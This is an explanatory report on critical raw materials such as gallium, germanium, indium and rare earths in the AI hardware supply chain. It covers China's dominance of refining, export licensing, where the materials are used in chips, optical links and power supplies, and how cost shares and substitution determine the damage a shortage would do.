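# Critical raw materials in the AI hardware supply chain, and whether mineral export controls can shape AI development

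## What are critical raw materials, and why do so few countries supply them?

Gallium is a soft, silvery metal that manufacturers combine with arsenic or nitrogen to make semiconductors for lasers, radio equipment and power electronics. About 99% of the world's newly produced gallium comes from China. Schnebele (2026), in the *Gallium* chapter of the US Geological Survey's yearly mineral statistics, put 2025 output at 900,000 kilograms in China, 6,000 in Russia and 3,000 in Japan, with no production elsewhere. These quantities are tiny by the standards of heavy industry, and about forty lorries could carry the whole world's supply for a year.

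Gallium is one of several dozen metals and minerals that governments call critical raw materials. AI chips, the optical links between them and chipmaking machines use small amounts of these materials, and Chinese plants refine most of them. Since 2023 China has restricted exports of gallium and a growing list of others. According to *Beyond Rare Earths*, a 2025 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, observers widely saw the first restrictions as retaliation for American, Japanese and Dutch limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. How much such restrictions can harm AI development depends first on why so few countries supply these materials and how easily others could start.

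### From ore to data centre

A critical raw material is one that an economy needs and whose supply is at risk because few sources or substitutes exist. The Energy Act of 2020 defines the term in US law, and the US Geological Survey (USGS) keeps the official list, which has 60 entries in USGS's *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* (2026). Risk analysis did not determine every entry. The draft of the current list dropped arsenic and tellurium; the final version restored them and added boron, phosphate rock, metallurgical coal and uranium, the last two after presidential orders asked officials to consider them. Metallurgical coal now makes up 57% of the value of the critical materials that the United States produces. The official list is therefore a poor guide to which materials matter for chips.

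Rare earths are seventeen chemically similar metals, among them neodymium, dysprosium, yttrium and scandium. Johnston (2026) explains in *Rare Earths* that, despite their name, they are fairly abundant in the Earth's crust, but deposits rich enough to mine are less common than for most minerals. A by-product metal is one that producers recover only while processing something else. Gallium comes from aluminium ore, and germanium and indium come mostly from zinc. Refining means separating and purifying a material until industry can use it.

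Gallium goes through many processing steps before it reaches a data centre. It starts as a trace in bauxite, the main ore of aluminium, at about 50 grams per tonne. A plant that turns bauxite into alumina (aluminium oxide) can extract it as "low-purity" metal, which is already 99.99% gallium. Semiconductors need purer metal, so a second refiner purifies it further. Another company combines the pure metal with arsenic, grows a crystal of gallium arsenide and slices it into wafers. Device makers then deposit thin crystalline layers on a wafer and cut it up into lasers or circuits. These components go into modules, which go into the servers and network switches of data centres that supply compute, the computing power available to train and run AI models. The United States mostly consumes gallium late in this chain, with compound wafers making up about 79% of its consumption, according to USGS's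 *Gallium Statistics and Information*.

The length of the supply chain makes dependence on China easy to miss. China's share drops to around 50% for high-purity gallium, according to CSIS, and is lower still for compounds and wafers. US customs data also obscure the dependence. Between 2021 and 2024, Canada supplied 28% of American gallium metal imports, Japan 22%, China 18% and Germany 16%. But Canada and Germany produce no primary gallium, so they must be selling metal recovered from scrap or bought from other countries, and the bought metal nearly always originates in China. Japan's refiners use roughly 40% domestic scrap and 60% Chinese metal.

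### Putting a number on concentration

Economists measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. Take each supplier's share of the market, square it, add up the squares and multiply by 10,000:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares, which gives large suppliers extra weight. A market with ten equal suppliers has an index of 1,000, one with four equal suppliers has 2,500, and one with a single supplier has the maximum of 10,000. US competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

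The economist Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index for each layer of the AI supply chain, from minerals up to the use of finished models. Gallium is easy to check by hand. The three producers' outputs add up to 909,000 kilograms, which gives China 99.01%, Russia 0.66% and Japan 0.33%. The squares are 0.98030, 0.00004 and 0.00001, and the index comes to about 9,804. Dividing 10,000 by that figure gives the number of equal-sized producers that would yield the same result: 1.02. (Schnebele's own world total, rounded to 900,000, would have made China's share exactly 100%. Akimitsu uses the sum of the listed producers wherever it exceeds the published total.)

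The table compares gallium with three other minerals and two steps in chipmaking. Advanced packaging joins logic and memory chips into an accelerator, a chip designed for AI calculations. EUV lithography uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuit patterns. The mining and reserve shares are based on the latest Geological Survey figures, from Schnebele and Johnston, Saloum's *Tungsten* (2026) and Stewart's *Graphite (Natural)* (2026). The refining shares and the indices come from Akimitsu.

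| Material or step | Share of reserves | Share of mining or primary production | Share of refining or manufacture | Highest index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | no reserves counted | China 99% | (primary production is itself refining) | 9,804 |
| Rare earths | China 52% | China 69% | China 90% | 8,100 |
| Tungsten | China 53% | China 79% | no figure | 6,242 (mining) |
| Natural graphite | China 32% | China 78% | China 93% | 8,649 |
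| Advanced packaging | – | – | TSMC (Taiwan) 90% | 8,100 |
| EUV lithography | – | – | ASML (Netherlands) 100% | 10,000 |

Some of these figures are imprecise. China's rare earth figure is its official production quota, which leaves out undocumented mining, so the true share is probably higher. Stewart's table yields 78% for Chinese graphite, while the text gives 82%; rounding in the world total accounts for part of the gap. Several of the indices are one share squared (90 times 90 for rare earth refining), because Akimitsu does not square the shares of suppliers that the source groups together. This makes little difference, since the refining index would rise by only 100 points even if a single rival held the remaining 10%.

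A more serious problem is that the table mixes countries with companies. Akimitsu's main finding is that scores rise from about 1,150 for the use of AI models to 1,410 for cloud computing, 4,174 for high-bandwidth memory, and the 8,000s and 9,000s for packaging and minerals. But the figures for models, cloud and memory count firms, while those for minerals count countries. This choice can change a score greatly. In the same paper, the developers of frontier models score around 500 when counted by firm and above 5,000 when counted by nationality. Part of the rise therefore comes from the change of unit. China's gallium, for example, comes from more than one company, and these companies compete for customers in ordinary trade.

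For export controls, though, it makes sense to count suppliers by country rather than by company. Competing refiners in the same country all need the same ministry's permission to ship, so for exports they behave as one seller. This makes gallium a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain with so few suppliers that one of them can stop what depends on it.

### The ore is not the scarce part

China does not hold most of the ore for most of these minerals, so other countries can do more than find substitutes or build stockpiles. Reserves are the part of a mineral deposit that miners can extract at a profit with present prices and technology. China has 1.3% of the world's cobalt reserves, for example, but refines 79% of the cobalt. Akimitsu calculated the same index for reserves as for mining and refining. For graphite, the index rises from 1,833 for reserves to 6,114 for mining and 8,649 for refining.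 For cobalt, it rises from 2,815 to 5,562 to 6,241, and for rare earths from 3,394 to 5,054 to 8,100. The index for copper, which dozens of countries could mine, follows the same pattern at lower values.

Gallium has no reserve figure, since nobody mines it for its own sake. World bauxite contains more than a million tonnes of it, over a thousand years of supply at the 2025 rate. *De-risking Gallium Supply Chains*, an earlier CSIS study by Funaiole, Hart and Powers-Riggs, described how Chinese aluminium companies turned to foreign bauxite because mining it at home was dirty and earned little. In 2022 Guinea supplied 56% of China's bauxite imports.

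Akimitsu concludes that the concentration is "built" and that policy can therefore change it. That seems right for gallium and graphite, but it needs qualifying for rare earths and tungsten, because China also holds about half of the known reserves of each, far more than any other country. Those reserves gave China an early advantage, which its refining industry then increased.

The lead is still growing in most markets. The International Energy Agency (IEA) found that the top refining country's average share across key energy minerals, excluding rare earths, rose from 70% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. Rare earth refining was very highly concentrated and became slightly less so over the period because of new American projects and more output from Malaysia. In *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks*, the IEA put China's share at around 60% of mining for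 the rare earths used in magnets, above 90% of refining and almost 95% of finished permanent magnets. China's share rises at each stage from mine to magnet, the reverse of the pattern for gallium.

### How gallium production left everywhere else

In the Bayer process, alumina refineries use hot caustic soda to dissolve the aluminium out of crushed bauxite, leaving the waste rock behind. They then precipitate alumina from the liquid, called Bayer liquor. Gallium is chemically similar to aluminium and dissolves with it, but most of it stays in the liquor when the alumina precipitates. Because refineries reuse the liquor, the gallium builds up. To collect it, operators run the liquor through a resin that binds gallium, wash the metal off the resin and recover it from the wash by electrolysis.

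Extracting gallium this way requires an alumina refinery but no new mine, and China built a great many refineries over two decades. According to Funaiole and colleagues, Chinese aluminium production grew from 4.2 million tonnes in 2000 to 40.2 million in 2022, with the help of subsidies and tax breaks. The government also required aluminium producers to install gallium extraction capacity (the later CSIS brief describes officials as "encouraging" the big state-owned firms to do so, which may have amounted to a requirement). Chinese output of low-purity gallium rose from 22 tonnes in 2005 to 444 tonnes in 2015.

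Demand for gallium did not keep pace with supply, and the surplus made prices swing through much of the 2010s. Many producers outside China stopped producing it. According to Schnebele, Kazakhstan ended primary production in 2013, Hungary in 2015 and Germany in 2016. Ukraine most likely stopped in 2022, and the United States had stopped in 1987. Each closure made commercial sense. A European alumina refinery could drop gallium without affecting its main business, and its customers could buy the metal more cheaply from China, so neither had a reason to pay extra to keep a second source.

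China then kept building, and its plants can now produce 1.6 million kilograms a year, though they actually produce 900,000. The idle capacity alone is nearly six times the total capacity of all other countries, most of which is also idle. Any investor considering reopening a plant in Germany or Hungary has to account for that surplus, since Chinese producers could oversupply the market again as soon as the plant started selling. Akimitsu treats this as a coordination failure, because a plant is profitable only if feedstock and buyers are both assured, and no single firm can assure them against a rival able to cut its price. The IEA also estimates that, outside the dominant supplier, a refining project costs around 50% more to operate and between 20% and more than 150% more to build.

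Technology added another barrier. The Chinese chemical company Sunresin developed a resin for gallium recovery that, according to CSIS, captures more metal per cycle than older methods and lasts longer. Sunresin makes as much as 90% of the world's supply of this resin. China's large gallium industry buys enough of it to keep the price low, which in turn keeps Chinese gallium cheap. Other extraction methods exist, and European plants produced gallium before Sunresin became dominant. But those methods cost more to run, which makes it hard to compete with Chinese producers that have 700 tonnes of spare capacity.

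### Why a higher price brings out little extra metal

A shortage of most goods raises their price, which leads producers to supply more, but the supply of by-product metals responds only weakly to price. In *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (2024), the USGS estimated the short-run price elasticity of supply at 0.40 for gallium and 0.69 for germanium, which means a 10% rise in price increases supply by about 4% and 7% respectively. These are rough estimates because the markets are small and opaque, but both are well below 1, the value at which supply would grow in proportion to price.

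Alumina refineries decide how much bauxite to process based on the market for aluminium, which producers sell by the tens of millions of tonnes a year. Gallium is a by-product, with worldwide output of under a thousand tonnes, so a refinery would not process more bauxite even if the gallium price doubled. It could extract more gallium from the liquor already flowing through the plant, but only up to the capacity of its recovery equipment. A refinery without a recovery circuit can't produce gallium at any price until somebody builds one.

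Supply is therefore limited by both the flow of the main metal and the amount of recovery equipment. For gallium, equipment is by far the tighter limit. Western refineries handle about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. Akimitsu cites a 2016 assessment by Frenzel and colleagues that put potential supply from existing bauxite and zinc processing at five times current production. The low elasticity therefore applies over a year or so. Over a longer period, supply could respond strongly if someone pays for the recovery equipment and expects to be able to sell the metal.

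The supply of metals that come from zinc can also shrink for reasons unrelated to those metals. Smelters normally charge mining companies a fee for turning concentrated ore into metal, but those fees have collapsed. The benchmark for copper was zero in 2026, and the IEA reports that fees for zinc and lead have turned negative. If a zinc smelter outside China closes, its germanium or indium output stops too, however much chipmakers would have paid for it. For now, indium supply is still less concentrated than gallium supply because the smelters are spread across more countries. USGS's *Indium* (2026) lists 760 tonnes from China in 2025, 180 from South Korea and 65 from Japan, with smaller amounts from Canada, France and Belgium.

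### The ways a government can restrict exports

A dominant share of production gives a government leverage only if it can control what leaves the country. The mildest tool is an export tax, which raises the price for foreign buyers but leaves them free to buy. A quota caps the total quantity exported. A ban forbids sales to a named country or class of user, or to all foreign buyers. The Democratic Republic of Congo, which mines nearly three quarters of the world's cobalt, banned cobalt exports in February 2025 because prices were low. In October it replaced the ban with a quota, set at 96,600 tonnes a year for 2026 and 2027.

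The USGS lists fourteen countries that have or plan export bans, mostly on raw ore, concentrates or scrap. Indonesia bans exports of nickel ore, and Gabon plans to ban exports of manganese ore from 2029. Countries usually impose these bans to make foreign companies process the ore locally. China already has the refineries and relies mainly on export licences instead. These are government permits that an exporter needs for each sale abroad. Their legal basis is the control of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses.

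Export licensing gives officials far more discretion than a ban, which is public, applies to everyone it names and can only be relaxed openly. Officials can grant a licence, refuse it, ask for more documents or delay a decision. They can approve exports to a carmaker but not to a defence contractor, and can loosen or tighten supply from month to month as negotiations proceed, without publishing a new rule. When China introduced licensing for gallium, its commerce ministry stressed that the measure did not target any specific country. South Korean sources nevertheless told CSIS that firms there had waited months for permits and that some applications had failed. Buyers in this position cannot easily tell whether a delay is administrative or deliberate. Discretion can also help buyers. After tightening its rare earth controls in 2025, China began to give selected exporters general licences,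 which spare them a separate application for every shipment.

Licences often come with end-user rules, which require the exporter to state who will finally use the material and for what. Every gallium shipment needed a committed end use, and storage did not count as one. USGS's *Gallium* (2025) recorded that this made it hard to rebuild stocks outside China. The paperwork also shows the ministry which companies depend on which suppliers. China later banned gallium sales to the United States and held companies in any country responsible for passing the metal on. A Japanese refiner with one American customer then had to decide whether keeping that customer was worth risking its whole supply of raw gallium.

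The last kind of restriction covers know-how and equipment. In January 2025 China added resin-based technology for extracting gallium from alumina liquor to its control list, and industry sources told CSIS that exports of the high-performance resin had stopped entirely. Withholding the resin makes any plant that might replace Chinese supply slower to build and more expensive to run. It doesn't affect gallium buyers at first, whereas withholding the metal hurts them within months, once their stocks run down.

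## Where does AI hardware use these materials?

The processors that train and run AI models consist almost entirely of silicon. The AI hardware supply chain uses gallium, germanium, indium and the rare earths mainly in other equipment: the lasers that link accelerators, the circuits that supply them with power, the disk drives that store data, and the factory machines that make the chips.

AI hardware can depend on a material in three ways. Some materials stay in the product, like the copper in a heatsink. Factories use up others, such as helium, during production. Others are part of the factory's machines, like the yttrium coating inside an etching tool. Taking a server apart and weighing its contents reveals only the materials that stayed in the product, so published inventories of AI hardware miss much of the dependence.

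### Inside an accelerator

The most detailed inventory covers Nvidia's A100, the accelerator that AI training clusters used most between 2020 and late 2023. *From FLOPs to Footprints* (Falk, Corrêa et al., 2025) lists its composition element by element. Cloud providers supplied broken cards. Analysts ground up each group of components, burned off the plastic at 500°C, dissolved the residue in acid and identified the elements from the light they emit in a hot plasma.

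They found 32 elements. Copper accounts for 1,374 grams of a card that weighs about 1.5 kilograms, according to the group's companion study, *More than Carbon* (2025). Nearly all of it is in the heatsink, the block of metal that draws heat away from the processor. Iron comes next with 45.5 grams, then tin (20.3), silicon (13.4) and nickel (11.1). The processor and its memory together contain only 3.7 grams of silicon. The whole card has 0.2 grams of palladium, which protects electrical contacts from corrosion, and 0.04 grams of gold. *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (2026) used modelling and similarly attributed almost all the metal depletion caused by producing a card to parts other than the processor and memory.

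The A100 list has no gallium, germanium, indium or rare earths. For gallium, this is fairly good evidence of absence, because the analysts chose one of their acid treatments specifically to help detect difficult elements, including gallium. It isn't proof, because the same treatment targeted tantalum, which is also missing even though chipmakers line the copper wiring of advanced chips with it. Tungsten is missing too, although memory chips certainly contain some. The analysis left between 2% and 8% of each component group unidentified, and its smallest figures seem unreliable, since the text and the table differ by a factor of a thousand on beryllium. An A100 probably contains traces of several metals that the list omits, but is unlikely to contain grams of them.

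### The logic is silicon

AI chips are made from silicon, though accounts of the mineral trade often give the impression that they are made from gallium or germanium. CSIS's *From Mine to Microchip*, for example, lists computer processors among the uses of germanium wafers, although the same brief names silicon as the most common wafer material. The confusion is understandable because gallium compounds and germanium are also semiconductors, and the first transistors used germanium. The industry switched to silicon in the 1960s, largely because silicon grows a stable oxide that insulates one part of a circuit from another, and still uses it for logic.

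Advanced processors still contain a little germanium. Chipmakers grow a silicon-germanium alloy at the ends of some transistors, where it squeezes the neighbouring silicon crystal and lets current flow faster. The A100's processor measures about 8.3 square centimetres. If a 50-nanometre layer of this alloy covered all of it, and 40% of the alloy's atoms were germanium, the chip would contain less than a tenth of a milligram of germanium.

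Gallium could in principle serve as a dopant, an impurity that chipmakers add to silicon to change how it conducts, and CSIS includes it in a list of dopants. In practice boron usually does that job. Even a heavy dose of gallium, 10¹⁵ atoms per square centimetre, would come to very little:

8.3 cm² × 10¹⁵ atoms per cm² = 8.3 × 10¹⁵ atoms ≈ 1 microgram

A million processors would then need one gram.

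China produces 79% of the world's raw silicon and 75% of its high-purity polysilicon, according to CSIS. The polysilicon share probably reflects solar panels more than chips, since chip wafers need a purer grade that comes largely from Germany, the United States and Japan. Japan and South Korea make most of the wafers.

### What a chip factory uses up

Turning a wafer into chips takes hundreds of steps, in which machines deposit thin films, print patterns on them, etch away the unwanted parts and polish the surface flat. Only some of the materials used in these steps end up in the chip.

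Tungsten remains in the finished chip. Manufacturers often use it where the wiring meets the silicon because copper, though a better conductor, diffuses into silicon and ruins transistors. They deposit the tungsten from tungsten hexafluoride gas, which reacts with hydrogen and leaves solid metal in holes only tens of nanometres wide. A tungsten film 200 nanometres thick across a standard 300-millimetre wafer weighs roughly a quarter of a gram, and polishing then removes much of it. Cobalt has replaced tungsten in some logic chips, and molybdenum is starting to replace it in some memory chips.

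Chipmakers use cerium, the most abundant rare earth, to polish the glass insulation between transistors. Cerium oxide is the abrasive in the polishing slurry, and none of it remains on the chip if the cleaning goes well. The particles bond briefly with the glass and pull material away, so the slurry cuts faster than an ordinary abrasive of the same hardness. Polishing slows sharply when the slurry reaches silicon nitride, so manufacturers put a nitride layer at the depth where polishing should end. Silica slurries can also polish glass, but with less control over where they stop.

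Chipmakers use helium to cool wafers during etching. Etching heats the wafer, and the vacuum chamber has no air to carry the heat away, so the machine passes helium through the narrow gap between the wafer and the cooled plate that holds it. Helium works well here because it conducts heat very well and is chemically inert. Other gases can replace helium in some uses, and factories can capture and reuse part of it, but it is hard to replace for wafer cooling.

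### Why etching tools need yttrium

An etching tool removes material with plasma, a gas so energised that its molecules break up into ions and highly reactive fragments. In a fluorine plasma, fluorine combines with silicon to form silicon tetrafluoride, a gas that pumps carry away. Electric fields drive ions straight down at the wafer, so the tool can cut deep, narrow holes. Accelerators depend heavily on this step because their high-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips with vertical connections running through them, and manufacturers have to etch a hole for each connection.

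The plasma also attacks the chamber. Quartz parts, which are silicon dioxide, slowly turn to gas just as the wafer does. Aluminium oxide lasts longer, but fluorine converts its surface to aluminium fluoride, which doesn't evaporate and can flake off. A flake that lands on a wafer may be bigger than the features the tool is etching, and it can ruin the chip beneath it.

Yttrium oxide resists both kinds of damage. Fluorine turns its surface into yttrium fluoride or oxyfluoride, which hardly evaporate and stay on the coating, and the heavy yttrium atoms are hard for ions to knock loose. Toolmakers therefore spray yttrium oxide onto the chamber's inner parts, often in a layer about a tenth of a millimetre thick. Covering one square metre at that thickness takes about 500 grams of the oxide, or 400 grams of yttrium, plus whatever powder misses the part. No yttrium ends up in the chip. But the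 coating wears out, and factories regularly send parts away to be stripped and recoated, so they keep needing yttrium after they buy the tool.

Chipmaking machines contain other rare earths as well. Strong magnets of neodymium, iron and boron drive the motors that position wafers inside lithography machines.

### Links made of light

Training a large model requires thousands of accelerators that constantly exchange results. Copper cables can carry this data a couple of metres, enough to connect accelerators within a rack. Over longer distances the electrical signal fades too much, so a module called a transceiver at each end of the link converts the signal to light and back.

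Silicon is a poor light source. When an electron in a semiconductor drops to a lower energy level, it can release the difference as light, but in silicon this also requires the crystal to vibrate at the right moment, so the energy usually becomes heat. Gallium arsenide and indium phosphide can emit light without this vibration. Gallium arsenide lasers are cheap and serve links of up to about 100 metres. Indium phosphide lasers cover hundreds of metres to many kilometres because they emit at longer wavelengths, which glass fibre absorbs and distorts less.

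The lasers use little indium. A typical indium phosphide laser might measure 0.25 by 0.5 by 0.1 millimetres and contain about 0.05 milligrams of indium. A hundred million transceivers with eight such lasers each would contain 40 kilograms. Even if manufacturers lost 95% of the indium during production, they would need 800 kilograms, about a thousandth of China's 2025 indium output. The scarce item is the substrate, the polished crystal wafer on which manufacturers build the laser, because few companies can grow indium phosphide crystals with few enough defects.

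Many newer transceivers use silicon photonics, in which a silicon chip guides light and encodes data on it. One laser can then feed several channels, so a transceiver needs fewer lasers, but those lasers must still be made from a compound semiconductor. The silicon chips also contain a thin layer of germanium, which absorbs incoming light and turns it back into current.

Germanium has a larger role in the fibre itself. Germanium dioxide in the glass core raises its refractive index, so light reflects off the boundary with the surrounding glass instead of leaking out. A kilometre of the standard fibre for long links contains less than ten milligrams of germanium, though manufacturers lose a good deal more than that in production. The IEA says germanium has few substitutes in high-performance fibre. One alternative is a core of pure silica inside glass that contains fluorine, which lowers the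 refractive index of the outer layer instead. Undersea cables already use this design, but it costs more.

### Power supplies

Electricity reaches a data centre at thousands of volts, but a processor runs on about one volt. Transformers, rack power supplies and regulators on the card lower the voltage in stages, and the current rises as the voltage falls. The current in an A100 can peak at 600 to 1,000 amperes, according to *More than Carbon*.

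Each stage of power conversion wastes some power as heat. Converters switch current on and off very rapidly, and gallium nitride transistors switch faster than silicon ones and lose less energy each time. Faster switching also allows smaller coils and capacitors. The transistors themselves can be smaller too, because gallium nitride withstands a stronger electric field before it breaks down. Manufacturers usually grow gallium nitride as a film a few micrometres thick on an ordinary silicon wafer. A 200-millimetre wafer with a five-micrometre film holds about 0.8 grams of gallium.

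Data centres can convert power without gallium. Silicon transistors still handle much of this conversion, and Falk and colleagues found no gallium in the A100's regulators. Silicon carbide is another option at high voltages. Going back to silicon would mean larger converters and more waste heat, which becomes a bigger drawback as designers fit more power into each rack.

### Drives, fans and pumps

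A hard disk stores data on spinning platters and reads it with an arm that swings across them. The arm's motor needs a strong magnetic field in a small space, which neodymium magnets provide. A full-size drive typically contains ten to twenty grams of magnet, whereas an electric car's motor contains one or two kilograms, about as much as a hundred drives.

AI clusters keep the data they are actively using on flash memory, which has no moving parts, and put bulk storage on hard disks, which are cheaper but contain rare-earth magnets. Fans and cooling pumps may also contain these magnets, though their designers can switch to ferrite, an iron-based magnet, if they accept a heavier motor. *Metals at scale for AI at scale* (Allgood and Hulak, 2025) describes a pilot by Microsoft and Western Digital to recover magnets from old drives, which are another source of supply.

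### How much of world demand is this?

By weight, a data centre is mostly building, wiring and cooling. Allgood and Hulak estimate that it uses 60 to 75 tonnes of minerals per megawatt of capacity, mainly in the power and cooling systems. About 12 tonnes of that is copper, and including the power connections on and near the site raises the copper total to 26 tonnes. Accelerators contribute a modest share. If nothing else drew power, one megawatt would run 2,500 A100s at 400 watts each, and these would contain 3.4 tonnes of copper.

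IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that data centres' gallium demand in 2030 could equal up to 10% of today's supply. The Oregon Group's *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030*, an investment newsletter's account of the same work, puts data centres' 2030 demand at 2% of total 2024 demand for copper and silicon, 3% for rare earths and 11% for gallium.

The IEA's copper estimate of 512,000 tonnes may be high. Allgood and Hulak expect world capacity to almost double to more than 100 gigawatts by 2030, which means adding about 10 gigawatts a year. At 26 tonnes per megawatt, that would take 260,000 tonnes of copper a year, about half the IEA's figure, though the share is small under either estimate.

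The gallium estimate is harder to reconcile with how little gallium the devices use. A tenth of current output is about 90 tonnes. Even if gallium nitride makers wasted nine-tenths of their gallium and so used 8 grams per wafer, 90 tonnes would make eleven million wafers a year, many times what that industry produces now. A 150-millimetre gallium arsenide wafer takes more, about 30 grams, but yields some 200,000 small lasers. The IEA said "up to" 10%, which is best read as a ceiling.

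For most of these materials, data centres are minor customers. The IEA found that electric vehicles, batteries, renewables and power grids remain the main source of growth in demand for rare earths. Copper goes to those same industries, as Latitude Media's *The risks of the AI energy supply chain overlap* points out, so a grid operator and a data centre developer may well be bidding for the same cable. Tungsten is used mostly in cutting tools and hard alloys, and less in armour-piercing ammunition. Chipmakers share yttrium with makers of jet engines and gas turbines, who need it for heat-resistant coatings, and helium with hospitals, which need it for MRI scanners.

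Defence is a more direct competitor for gallium and germanium. Military radar uses gallium nitride, and night-vision equipment uses lenses made of germanium, which is transparent to infrared light. Phones and cars also use gallium chips. Fibre accounts for about a third of germanium demand, according to CSIS, and data centres buy fibre alongside telephone and internet companies. Most indium goes into the transparent conducting layer of flat screens. But data centres and telecoms networks are the main customers for indium phosphide lasers, and neither can easily draw on material meant for another industry.

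The suppliers in the table are the main sources of the raw or refined material, unless the entry names a later stage.

| Material | Function | Type of use | Available substitute | Main supplier country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | Wafers for logic and memory | Stays in product | None for logic | China (raw silicon), Japan (wafers) |
| Copper | Wiring, heatsinks, power distribution | Stays in product | Aluminium in some cables | Chile (mining), China (refining) |
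| Palladium | Protects electrical contacts | Stays in product | Gold or nickel plating | Russia |
| Tungsten | Connects wiring to transistors | Stays in product | Cobalt or molybdenum in some layers | China |
| Helium | Cools wafers in a vacuum | Consumed in manufacture | Few; recycling reduces the need | United States, Qatar |
| Cerium | Polishes glass insulation | Consumed in manufacture | Silica slurry, with less control | China |
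| Yttrium | Protects the walls of etching chambers | In factory machines | Aluminium oxide, with more particles | China |
| Indium (as indium phosphide) | Lasers for longer links | Stays in product | None as good; silicon photonics needs fewer lasers | China |
| Gallium (as gallium arsenide) | Lasers for short links | Stays in product | Indium phosphide lasers; copper over a few metres | China |
| Gallium (as gallium nitride) | Efficient power conversion | Stays in product | Silicon or silicon carbide | China |
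| Germanium | Fibre cores and light detectors | Stays in product | Pure-silica fibre; indium-based detectors | China |
| Neodymium | Magnets in drives, fans and lithography machines | Stays in product; in factory machines | Flash storage for drives; ferrite magnets for fans | China |

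## How could a shortage of a cheap material slow AI?

AI hardware uses gallium, indium and yttrium by the gram or the milligram, so even a steep price rise should add little to the cost of a data centre. A shortage could do more harm, because a factory that lacks a coating powder or a tiny piece of laser crystal may be unable to finish a machine worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. How much that slows AI depends on how much hardware goes unbuilt and for how long.

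### Why the price hardly matters

Suppose a product costs C to make, and each unit contains a quantity x of some material with price p. The material's cost share, θ, is the fraction of the product's cost that goes on it:

θ = px / C

If the price rises by Δp and the recipe stays the same, the product's cost rises by xΔp. Dividing by C gives

ΔC / C = θ × (Δp / p)

The percentage rise in a product's cost equals the material's share of that cost times the percentage rise in the material's price. Akimitsu derives the same rule for small price changes, even if producers can change their mix of inputs. For large changes, the rule gives an upper limit on the rise in cost, because producers will use less of an expensive material if they can.

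At $687 a kilogram, a gram of gallium costs about 69 cents. If a $300,000 server contained one gram, a tenfold rise in the gallium price would add $6.18 to the server's price, an increase of 0.002%. With a hundred grams, the increase would still be only 0.2%.

A material's share of costs is much larger earlier in the supply chain. According to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026), rare earths make up around 40% of the cost of a permanent magnet but less than 1% of the value of a car. Tripling their price would therefore raise the cost of a magnet by about 80%. The IEA estimates that a car would cost just 0.1% more, which implies that rare earths account for only 0.05% of its cost. A magnet maker with fixed-price contracts could go out of business before it could pass the increase on, even though a carmaker would barely notice it.

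The shares are similarly small in computing. *Macroeconomic Effects of Rare Earths Supply Chain Disruptions*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) by Bogmans, Jerez-Osses and colleagues (2026), estimates that American semiconductor makers spend 0.09% of their input budget on rare earths, and that makers of computer storage devices spend 0.21% on rare-earth magnets. Shares this small matter only when prices rise extremely. Yttrium's price in Europe rose by as much as 4,400% in 2025. If every rare earth had done the same, chipmakers' input costs would have risen by about 4%, an unwelcome increase but one that an industry with AI's demand could afford.

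### What happens when the material is missing

The cost-share rule assumes that buyers can still get the material. If they can't, the damage depends on how easily they can replace it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs producers use when the inputs' relative price changes by 1%. If the elasticity is zero, producers need the inputs in fixed proportions, so losing half the supply of one input halves output, however cheap that input was.

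Bogmans and colleagues use a standard production function that covers the cases in between. In a simplified version with two inputs, θ is again the material's cost share, m is the fraction of the material still available, σ is the elasticity of substitution, and the supply of everything else stays the same. The fraction of output that survives is

Q = [(1 − θ) + θ × m^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The table applies this to a case where 80% of the supply disappears and the material makes up 0.05% of the product's cost, as rare earths do in a car.

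| Elasticity of substitution | Output lost |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 7% |
| 0.1 | 53% |
| 0.015 | 78% |

The material is equally cheap in every row, but its low cost share protects the producer almost completely when the elasticity is above about 0.5 and very little when it is below about 0.1.

The IMF model applies the same logic to whole economies, where prices, wages and trade between industries also adjust. It simulates an 80% cut in rare-earth supplies. With an elasticity of 0.015 between rare earths and other inputs, which Bogmans and colleagues consider realistic for the first year, US GDP falls by 1.5% and American car output by 9%. With an elasticity of 0.8, meant for horizons beyond five years, the average GDP loss across the six countries in the study is 0.006%. The elasticity explains about 97% of the difference between the two cases, but it is also the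 number economists know least about. Direct evidence is thin, especially for the short run, so Bogmans and colleagues chose both values as scenarios.

Akimitsu cites a US Department of Energy estimate that, over the longer run, doubling the price of heavy rare earths would cut the amount used in certain magnets by about 43%. This implies an elasticity of about 0.8, the same as the IMF's long-run value. Most of the saving comes from using less of the material within the same design. Switching to a different material is rarer, even when it looks profitable. Engineers long expected aluminium to replace copper once copper cost three times as much, but the price ratio has stayed above 3.5 for most of the past five years without a mass switch.

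The elasticity of substitution in AI hardware varies by material and use. For gallium in power supplies, it is probably well above zero once designers have had time to go back to silicon. Lasers for long links have no comparable substitute for indium phosphide. In etching chambers, aluminium oxide could replace yttrium oxide, but chipmakers would first have to test whether the extra particles it sheds ruined too many chips. Until those tests finished, the practical elasticity would be close to zero.

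### How long stocks last

Inventories give companies time to make these adjustments. If a company holds enough material for n months and loses a fraction c of its supply, its stock lasts n/c months. A three-month stock covers a complete cutoff for three months, or a 25% cut for a year.

Low prices make it easier to prepare for a shortage, because a cheap material is also cheap to store. The IEA estimated in *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* (April 2026) that a stockpile covering one year of exposed magnet rare-earth imports for all countries outside China would have a net operating cost of around $200 million. It later proposed a joint stockpile of 11 high-risk materials, which would cost about $900 million, according to The National's *China's rare earth export curbs may hit $6.5tn in global production* (2026). That sum would buy 3,000 of the $300,000 servers in the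 earlier example.

Wafers, lasers and finished modules in warehouses also serve as stocks, because they contain material that has already left China. An etching tool with a fresh yttrium coating can run until the coating wears out, so a cut in yttrium would not stop it immediately. But recovery would also be delayed when supply resumed, because the first shipments would have to go through every stage of manufacturing before they added any compute.

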